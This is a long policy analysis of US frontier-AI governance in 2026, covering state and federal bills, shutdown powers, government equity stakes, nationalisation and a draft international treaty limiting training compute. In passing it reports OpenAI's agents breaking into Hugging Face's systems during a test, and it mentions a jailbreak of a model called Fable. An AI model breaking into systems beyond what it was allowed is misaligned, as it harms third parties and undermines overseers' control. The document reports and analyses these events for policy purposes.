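California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early can entrench bad rules while waiting too long can leave people exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

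Proposals in California in November would go further, adding emergency shutdowns and independent monitors. A monitor who stayed with a company could notice a danger that an annual audit would miss. A state shutdown power would affect users far outside California, because a developer cannot easily switch off a hosted model only for Californians, just as Anthropic could not switch off Fable only for foreigners.

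The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have blocked compulsory monitors as a form of outside audit, but a shutdown power does not clearly fit any of its three protected areas. Under Trahan's floor, both measures would probably survive if they were more protective than federal law. *Broadband Breakfast's EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws (2026)* raises the question of who would decide whether they were. A rule that stops more models is not obviously more protective if it also takes a security tool away from hospitals.

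### The White House Accord and private regulators

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments to statutes. Its March 2026 legislative framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and favoured existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord leaves room for later regulation.

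The Accord transfers none of the seven decision rights. If an auditor finds a model dangerous, the company still decides whether to release it, and it can abandon the Accord without breaking any law. The Accord does not bind developers that have not signed. Its advantage is that the companies could start work within weeks, while the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days after enactment to write its main rules and companies at least a year to publish their risk plans and obtain their first audits.

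Other proposals would have the government license private bodies to do much of the regulating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers choose to submit to such a body in return for protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to be assessed by such bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations.

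Private assessors could afford scarce experts more easily than CAISI, the government's testing centre, which has $10 million a year. They could also compete to develop better tests. But an assessor that depends on a handful of developers for its income may hesitate to fail one of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

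The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Congress's audit office would report every year on the assessors' independence. These precautions are sensible, but their effect depends largely on how readily Commerce would revoke a licence when only a few organisations can do the work.

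An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would also have made the assessors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Few firms might take the job without immunity, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but immunity makes the threat of losing their licence their main reason to be strict.

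### Is a statute safer than discretion?

If the FRONTIER Act had applied to the June shutdown of Fable, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to explain in writing how the jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe of the required size. Anthropic would have seen the reasons and had a hearing, neither of which it got in June. Its main defence, that less capable models could find the same flaws, might still have been weak, because the bill disregards information only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than another general-purpose model.

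Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department could not have ordered Fable's shutdown, because the bill's emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred, and nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. Even if the jailbreak had been as serious as the White House believed, officials would have had to wait for such an incident. Before any incident, companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that they or the department identified as a risk, and the department would have to consider requiring them to prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk.

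The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so OpenAI could argue that the incident does not count. The exclusion should end as soon as a test affects anyone outside it.

Fixed thresholds also leave gaps that developers can exploit. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover companies with little revenue, however capable their models are, or companies that keep their models for internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers, but the threshold would need to fall if better methods made it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The EU's system is more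 flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

Critics of statutes also say that Congress works too slowly for this technology. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2026. However, a law that takes Congress years to pass can still let an official respond to an emergency in an afternoon, as Lutnick did with export controls.

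The more troubling objection is that a statute could make a bad order harder to challenge. Lutnick's order rested on a doubtful reading of export law, so its opponents could argue that he lacked the power to issue it. If Congress expressly authorises shutdowns, a company could argue only that the Secretary has misjudged the danger, and judges often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. The FRONTIER Act would also give the power to Commerce, the department that issued the June order, and let the Secretary appoint the official who writes the rules.

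A statute is therefore safer only if it limits the official's power as well as granting it. A written finding helps because a court can examine it. Published criteria help other developers, who learned almost nothing from Lutnick's private letters. The person who makes the finding should not also be negotiating with the company over something else. Judge Lin criticised the Pentagon for doing both in its dispute with Anthropic.

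An expiry date may be the most valuable safeguard on a shutdown order. In an ordinary American lawsuit, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could set a similar time limit on shutdown orders and require the government to persuade a judge, with secret evidence if necessary, before extending one. If officials delayed, the order would lapse. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the model stays offline during any delay, and the company may wait a week without receiving an answer.

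Fast review matters because the harm to a company happens quickly. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a right to petition a court within 60 days would have helped little. A judge would have needed to rule within days, probably with independent technical advisers.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them.

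*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, says Obernolte and other House Republicans are trying to pass an AI bill from the summer before the Democrats take over. The bill would give the government's testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget. Trahan has less reason to accept the July compromise now that her party will control the House. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she argues that Democrats cannot wait until the 2028 election to set rules.

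The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin calculates in *The Congress that could decide AI* that if every Democrat voted in favour, four Republican senators would be enough to pass a bill, while an override would take 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 House Republicans.

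Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably attainable, but he doubts that Congress could override a veto without making the rules much weaker. He sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches could attract very large majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also reports bipartisan support for rules on frontier models and 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. The law firm is more cautious about what will become law when different parties control Congress and the White House. The most ambitious proposal it describes, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. That bill seems much less likely to survive a veto.

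Trump's opposition has also reached Republican states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a committee of Utah's House without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Wiblin still wants California to act immediately as a stopgap, and a president cannot veto state laws.

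Democrats can also use their majorities to investigate AI policy and fund testing without passing a new statute on AI releases. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas on export decisions, the government's testing centre and how developers test their models. Lutnick has never published the reasons for the June order, but these inquiries could reveal them. Congress could also put money for the testing centre into a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. The money would improve the evidence behind future decisions, but the White House would still be as free as before to decide how to act on that evidence.

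## Government shareholdings and full nationalisation

Export orders, reviews and release rules give officials power over particular decisions while a company's owners keep their shares. Since June 2026 American politicians have also discussed having the government take some of those shares. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both like the idea, though Trump talks mainly about the money and Sanders also wants the voting rights. A few writers and politicians predict, recommend or plan for a complete government takeover.

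### Income without control, and control without income

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and to a vote at shareholders' meetings, which elect the board. A company can also issue shares that carry only some of these rights. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim contrasts two proposals for AI companies: publicly held non-voting shares, which would bring in money for citizens, and golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. In other industries, the US government already has holdings that resemble each of these.

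In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It converted $11.1 billion of chipmaking subsidies into shares and received no seat on the board, according to Thubron (2026) in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Other reports put the price at $8.9 billion because they leave out $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its stake gives it little influence. By July 2026 the stake had risen in value to $67 billion, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

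The US government holds a golden share in US Steel, a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. The share pays no dividends, but it means the company needs the president's consent to move production abroad or close certain plants. The R Street Institute reports that the administration has used this power to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

| Holding | Profits | Votes | Board seats | Vetoes |
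|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Almost 10% | Cast with the board on most matters | None | None |
| US Steel, 2025 | None | None in ordinary business | One independent director | Plant closures, moving production abroad and some other decisions |
| OpenAI, as discussed in 2026 | 5% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Sanders's bill | Half | Half | Yes, at every company | Through its votes |

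### The talks about OpenAI

News emerged on 4 June that US officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. According to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*, the talks centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as a payment to every household. Altman had suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. Anthropic was not in talks about giving shares to the government.

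In July the Financial Times reported a proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Artvoice, which relays the report, adds that Anthropic, Google and Meta were supposed to give up similar stakes, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The administration had not agreed on what to do with the shares. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put them into savings accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

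Trump told TIME that the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview, he firmly rejected nationalising the leading AI developers, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic was known by early December.

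A 5% stake on Intel's terms would transfer a small part of one decision right, the right to the profits. It becomes dangerous when combined with the powers officials already have. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, delaying an OpenAI model would reduce the value of its shares, while delaying an Anthropic model might increase it. Equal stakes in every developer would remove this bias but would still give the Treasury a reason to oppose any rule that made the industry less profitable.

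It is also doubtful how voluntary such a gift could be. Anthropic has been listed on the stock exchange since November, and directors who gave away 5% of a listed company would have to tell shareholders what the company got in return. If it got quicker approval of its models, the government would in effect be selling its decisions on safety.

### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. Its summary describes a one-time 50% tax on the equity of AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

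The companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. A founder with 40 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake in the company would fall from 40% to 20%. The tax applies to every class of share, presumably including the special class that lets Anthropic's trust elect directors.

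A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint representatives to each company's board. According to American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, these representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals, including worker welfare and public safety, even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

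Half the votes is just short of a majority, but it is enough to block anything that needs one. Sanders wants this power, and told reporters that the public should have "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission could oppose a training run, a release or the reappointment of a chief executive, and it would need few allies among the other shareholders to get its way. The bill would therefore give it some power over all seven decision rights. This is much closer to nationalisation than anything the Trump administration has done, although private investors would keep half of each company.

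The commission's independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss its members. If so, the list from Congress and the limit on party membership would matter less after the first appointments, because commissioners who wanted to keep their jobs would consider the president's wishes.

The public payout is less certain than the government's control. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the fund may not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic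 were worth $1.5 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $750 billion, and a 5% payout on that stake would be $37.5 billion a year. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, more than 20 times its recent annualised earnings. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

His office also says that the companies, not the government, will bear any losses if the companies fall in value. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund and the payments to citizens would still shrink with the share price.

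TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance in June. The Democrats' victory in November makes a hearing more likely, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and it would still face a filibuster and Trump's veto.

### Three versions of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expected AI to approach superintelligence, or abilities far beyond those of people, within a few years. He argued that once officials understood this, they would not leave it to start-ups that could not keep their secrets from China or be trusted with so much power. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would lead a project comparable to the Manhattan Project. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would help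 build an enormous computing centre.

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government, or contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. The developers would take part more or less voluntarily. The government would control the models' training, release, uses and weights, while investors might keep their shares and perhaps a profit. People often cite this arrangement as a prediction of nationalisation, but Aschenbrenner did not expect the state to buy the companies.

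The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, analysed a similar project in its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In its "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses its lead to take control of AI development worldwide. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep control of its own systems, use its technical lead to stop its rivals without causing a war, and prevent its leaders from abusing the technology. Failure at any of these could be disastrous, and MIRI considers the project too dangerous to attempt.

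Congress has so far only asked about the option, in bills that would not themselves have nationalised a company. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The essay interprets this as a sign of contingency planning. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the same phrase in a 2025 bill, which would have required the Department of Energy to prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

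### Two legal barriers

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than on a statute, and the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither allowed the seizure.

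Lawyers now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. Truman's seizure belonged in the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures and decided against it.

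No current statute authorises the seizure of an AI company. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so a president who seized Anthropic on his own authority would probably lose in court. An order that restricts a company is easier to defend because the president can usually cite a statute that arguably allows it, as Commerce did with export law in June. *Youngstown* therefore gives presidents a reason to prefer soft nationalisation.

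The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in Youngstown protects an AI company less than it protected the steel companies. The Court decided about eight weeks after the seizure, and the owners got their mills back. Officials who held an AI company for eight weeks could copy the weights, and no judge could be sure of getting every copy back. The ruling also does not stop Congress from authorising a takeover.

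If Congress authorised nationalisation, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for the private property it took. Courts normally set this at the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The government would also have to pay if it took only a model's weights, since the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property.

Sanders's bill is designed to avoid paying compensation by taking the shares as a tax, since courts do not normally regard taxes as takings. But a tax is usually paid in money. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken raisin growers' property when it required them to hand over part of their crop. Shareholders could argue that a demand for half of a company is more like that requirement than a tax. The government could answer that the companies would issue new shares, so nobody would lose a share they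 already held. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

### The price of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's stock-market listing has made its value easier to estimate, though press reports still disagree. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the $1.3 trillion figure at a closing price of about $97 a share. WGCU reports a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about $1.75 trillion at the close. The two probably count the shares differently. For OpenAI, the figures range from the $852 billion reported in July to the $1.4 trillion it was seeking in the autumn, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

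| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Both | $2.15 trillion | $3.15 trillion |
| Compared with a year's federal spending of about $7 trillion | 31% | 45% |

The government would probably borrow the money, and interest at 4% would cost between $86 billion and $126 billion a year. The money would not all be lost, because the government would own two companies with fast-growing revenue. But Google, Meta and xAI would still be free to develop frontier AI, and to buy only their AI divisions, the government would have to separate them from much larger businesses.

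Soft nationalisation could also make later full nationalisation cheaper. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking itself, so officials could not lower the price by announcing a takeover. But a company that had long needed government consent for every release and every customer might be worth much less to any buyer. Investors who expected this loss of value would sell early.

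### Arguments for a takeover

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). Supporters of a government takeover do not all share his politics, but most base their case on some combination of concerns about security, the race between developers, and accountability.

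The security argument is that a state project could protect model weights from theft by keeping them in classified buildings, vetting everyone with access and using the intelligence services to look for spies. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American companies. But the government has a mixed record of protecting its own secrets. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had copied personnel records on more than 20 million people, and in 2016 a group began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Putting the best models in one place would also mean that a single theft could expose all of them. Wiblin suggests that Congress could instead require companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, which would address the problem without a government purchase.

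Racing is a stronger argument, because the developers say they cannot stop it. On 30 November Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. He also suggested giving the government power to block training and releases, since only a law could bind every company. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on the same day. Anthropic had already put off training its next model for six weeks, but a company that waits alone risks falling behind.

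A single owner could stop all the developers at once without defining in law what counts as a dangerous model, but only if it wanted to. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because of competition with China, and a project under his control might move faster than the companies do now. MIRI's scenario has the same problem at the international level, because a national project would end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI but intensify the one with Beijing. If the government does want developers to slow down, the law that Amodei proposes would achieve much of the same effect at a fraction of the cost.

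Nobody elected Amodei or Altman, which is a good reason for democratic control over the most important decisions but a weaker one for state ownership, because voters would learn little about what a secret government project was doing. The White House has kept even its framework for voluntary reviews from the public, whereas Anthropic, as a listed company, must now publish its accounts and the main risks to its business.

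### Would the staff stay?

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, makes the practical case against coercion. The writer, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants and asks what would be left of the company. Much of a developer's success depends on luck and on knowledge that a few researchers carry in their heads. These people can easily change jobs, especially in California, where contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor have no legal force. Many are already rich. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for enormous sums and still had not caught up when the essay appeared.

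The essay traces the consequences through an invented scenario in which the government compels Anthropic to retrain a model without some of its refusals. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to be reorganised. Investors notice the political risk and pay less for the shares, which makes it harder for the company to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government has to rescue the company and demands board seats and security clearances in return. It ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

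The argument about staff is plausible, but the financial part is out of date because the essay appeared before Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November. A few resignations would now be less likely to force the company into a rescue. In the scenario, the government also coerces one developer while its rivals carry on. If the state took over all of them, researchers who wanted to do the same work would have fewer places to go, though some might move abroad or retire. The Manhattan Project attracted excellent scientists because they thought the work was urgent. Slower progress is an argument against a takeover only if the aim is speed. Axios reported before Thanksgiving that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. They might welcome a takeover that slowed the work down, but leave if it sped the work up.

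Convergence Analysis's report on soft nationalisation treats a full takeover as a last resort and gives further reasons to avoid one. American policymakers generally believe in private competition and would worry that a takeover would end the country's technological lead. At companies like Google, the leading AI divisions are closely tied to the rest of the business, whose long-term plans depend on them. Any complete takeover of the industry might also have to include Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips. Above all, the government could probably meet its security needs with some combination of lesser measures. This last reason has held up well, since in June the government stopped the release of one model and delayed another without buying any shares.

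### Concentrated power

A government that owned the best AI might also use it against its own citizens. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents, and tax inspectors can decline to harass the opposition. AI systems that did this work and obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that check. If several companies have comparable models, a journalist or a court can use one to examine what the government is doing with another. A single state project would leave nobody outside it with a comparable model.

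Supporters of state control can reply that a private owner with such a system would be just as dangerous and would face no election. This justifies giving the government power to stop a company, but it does not require giving the same officials the company's models. The danger is smaller when the people who can halt a project are not the ones who can use it, and full nationalisation would give both powers to the same people. Congress could require a state project to keep records that nobody can alter, admit inspectors who answer to the courts, and get approval from several people before changing whom the system obeys. These rules would help, but the president's appointees would have to enforce them inside a secret programme.

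The R Street Institute argues that lesser forms of control already do much of this harm. It calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both because they replace competition with political decisions. Its main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares for four decades. The economist Alfred Kahn, who led the board in the 1970s, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that the best solution was to abolish it. R Street expects AI companies to compete for officials' favour as the airlines did.

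The institute is also concerned about free speech. A government that can stop a steel company from closing a plant could put similar pressure on an AI company over its models' answers. The institute compares this to the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage. This is its best argument, because people increasingly get information from AI models and a private request to change an answer would be hard to detect.

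The argument is too broad, however, as a case against all government control. The airline board decided who could fly where and at what price. A power to stop a dangerous model gives officials much less opportunity to reward friends if they must provide written reasons and a quick hearing. R Street accepts generally applicable regulation and broad-based taxes. Its warnings apply best to arrangements that leave officials free to choose among companies, such as negotiated share deals and unpublished lists of trusted partners.

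### How far the United States has moved

The Cairo Review expects nationalisation to become a serious option only if its three stages of government involvement fail or a crisis occurs. Events up to December 2026 fit the stages unevenly.

- **Visibility:** the government has largely achieved this, but mostly by agreement. The Biden administration required reports on powerful models in 2023, under the Defense Production Act, and Trump revoked that order in 2025.
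- **Conditional permission:** officials gained a say over Fable, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but no federal statute makes this permanent. The restrictions on publishing weights that the essay also places here do not exist.
- **Operational integration:** Claude Gov is an early example, and Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA. The government does not yet direct any company's computing power.

The stages have not occurred in order. Intelligence and defence agencies were using Claude in 2024, two years before officials delayed a model's release. Military demand and fear of misuse seem to increase government control independently, so a company can be deeply involved in secret work and still release commercial products freely.

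The essay also names four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond. One is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe. This happened in April with Mythos. Ya Libnan reports that by November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely. It also reports that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

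Another trigger is officials learning of a training run or a leap in ability too late, or being unable to evaluate it themselves. Two signs of this are that the White House heard about the Fable jailbreak from Amazon and that the government's own testing centre is small. But no large training run is known to have surprised the government.

The third trigger, military dependence, has partly occurred. The Pentagon relied on Claude but could turn to other suppliers. It would be much more dependent if only one company could provide what it needed.

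The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has integrated frontier models into its armed forces in a way that threatens America's advantage. No shock of that size was publicly known by early December. Confirmation that China had stolen an American company's model weights might have the same effect, and would strengthen the argument that private companies cannot protect their weights.

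The US government has so far responded to these pressures with vetoes, reviews and contracts, which is consistent with the essay's prediction. But this is little evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, when Congress could authorise a seizure within days and decide on compensation later.

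## Treaties that would limit AI development

Some researchers propose treaties in which governments would promise one another that nobody on their territory will train certain models, whereas a national project would give a government its own frontier AI.

### What the promise depends on

The argument that treaties need domestic control has four steps:

1. Only states can make treaties.
2. Private companies train the models that a treaty would limit.
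3. A state's promise is credible only if the state can find out what its companies do and stop them.
4. A treaty therefore presupposes that each government has powers at home to inspect AI companies and forbid some of their work.

To carry out a treaty limiting AI development, a government needs the power to forbid training runs more than the power to inspect them. Other governments could find out some things for themselves, for example by watching data centres from satellites. But China cannot order a company in California to stop a training run, so the treaty would fail if Washington could not give that order either.

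None of the steps involves ownership. A government needs information about training and a veto over it, which is only part of one of the seven decision rights. It can leave the company's managers, profits and existing products alone. Ownership might make the promise less credible. A state that owned its AI developers could stop them quickly, but it could also hide a forbidden training run in a secret programme, where investors and journalists would learn less about it.

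The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, already restricts private industry, and the US government complied with it without buying any chemical plants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that applied the treaty's prohibitions to companies and let international inspectors into private plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. Inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000. The same law lets the president refuse any inspection he considers a threat to national security, so even a functioning treaty can have a large gap.

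Haydn Belfield's proposal for four international AI institutions and William MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project assume similar domestic powers.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a treaty in detail. Its four authors belong to MIRI, the institute that considers a national superintelligence project too dangerous to attempt. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an executive council that could later admit other powers. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere,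 someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The agreement would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and supervision, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. The largest Chinese model known by October 2026 took about 20 times the limit, judging by ChinaTalk's figures.

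To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what their owners do with them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each runs at half its theoretical speed of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 would take four years to reach the upper limit but two weeks to reach the lower one. A developer willing to skip the approval procedure could therefore exceed the lower limit without using a monitored facility.

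The proposal would also forbid research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, though it would still allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. It acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea, but cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a training run at the lower limit could produce a model as capable as one at the upper limit today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought about two years' worth of progress on its own. Without a research ban, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually, perhaps, ordinary home computers.

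The United States and China would each check the other's compliance independently, using methods that include intelligence gathering, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. The coalition would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could do part of this work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The coalition would interview some of the people who have the skills for the forbidden research, perhaps tens of thousands at most. If a state broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt its AI development by other means.

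The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for these measures, so it proposes introducing the agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding more demanding duties as support grows. It also warns that delay makes the agreement harder to verify, because chips spread, methods improve and governments may begin to build secret facilities.

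### Which states have the necessary powers

| Duty in the draft | Domestic power it requires | Whether any state had it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent training above 10²⁴ calculations | To forbid a training run | None known by statute; the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power |
| Approve and supervise training above 10²² | To license training and watch it | None known; the EU requires notice, and only from 10²⁵ |
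| Find existing chips | To make owners declare their chips, and to search for hidden ones | None known in full; China plans national monitoring of computing capacity |
| Track new chips | To follow sales at home and abroad | The United States in part, through export controls |
| Monitor the use of chips | To put inspectors, including foreign ones, into private data centres | None known |
| Stop certain research | To forbid work on particular methods | None known for AI |

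China may be better able to halt training than the table suggests, since a company like DeepSeek would find it hard to ignore a private instruction to stop. But this informal power is of little use in a treaty, because if the instruction leaves no public record, the US has to take China's word that anyone gave it.

By contrast, the United States' powers are mostly public, but they apply to exports. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips to shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. These controls let Washington restrict where chips go, at least on paper, but give officials no right to inspect a data centre in Texas or to ask what its owner is training there. The president could probably use the Defense Production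 Act to require some reporting again, as President Biden did in 2023, but a ban on training would need Congress.

A research ban would be the hardest power to obtain in the United States, where the First Amendment protects publication. The closest precedent is the law on nuclear weapons, which restricts even information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government used that law to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided how much such a law can restrict.

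### Chip controls and voluntary promises

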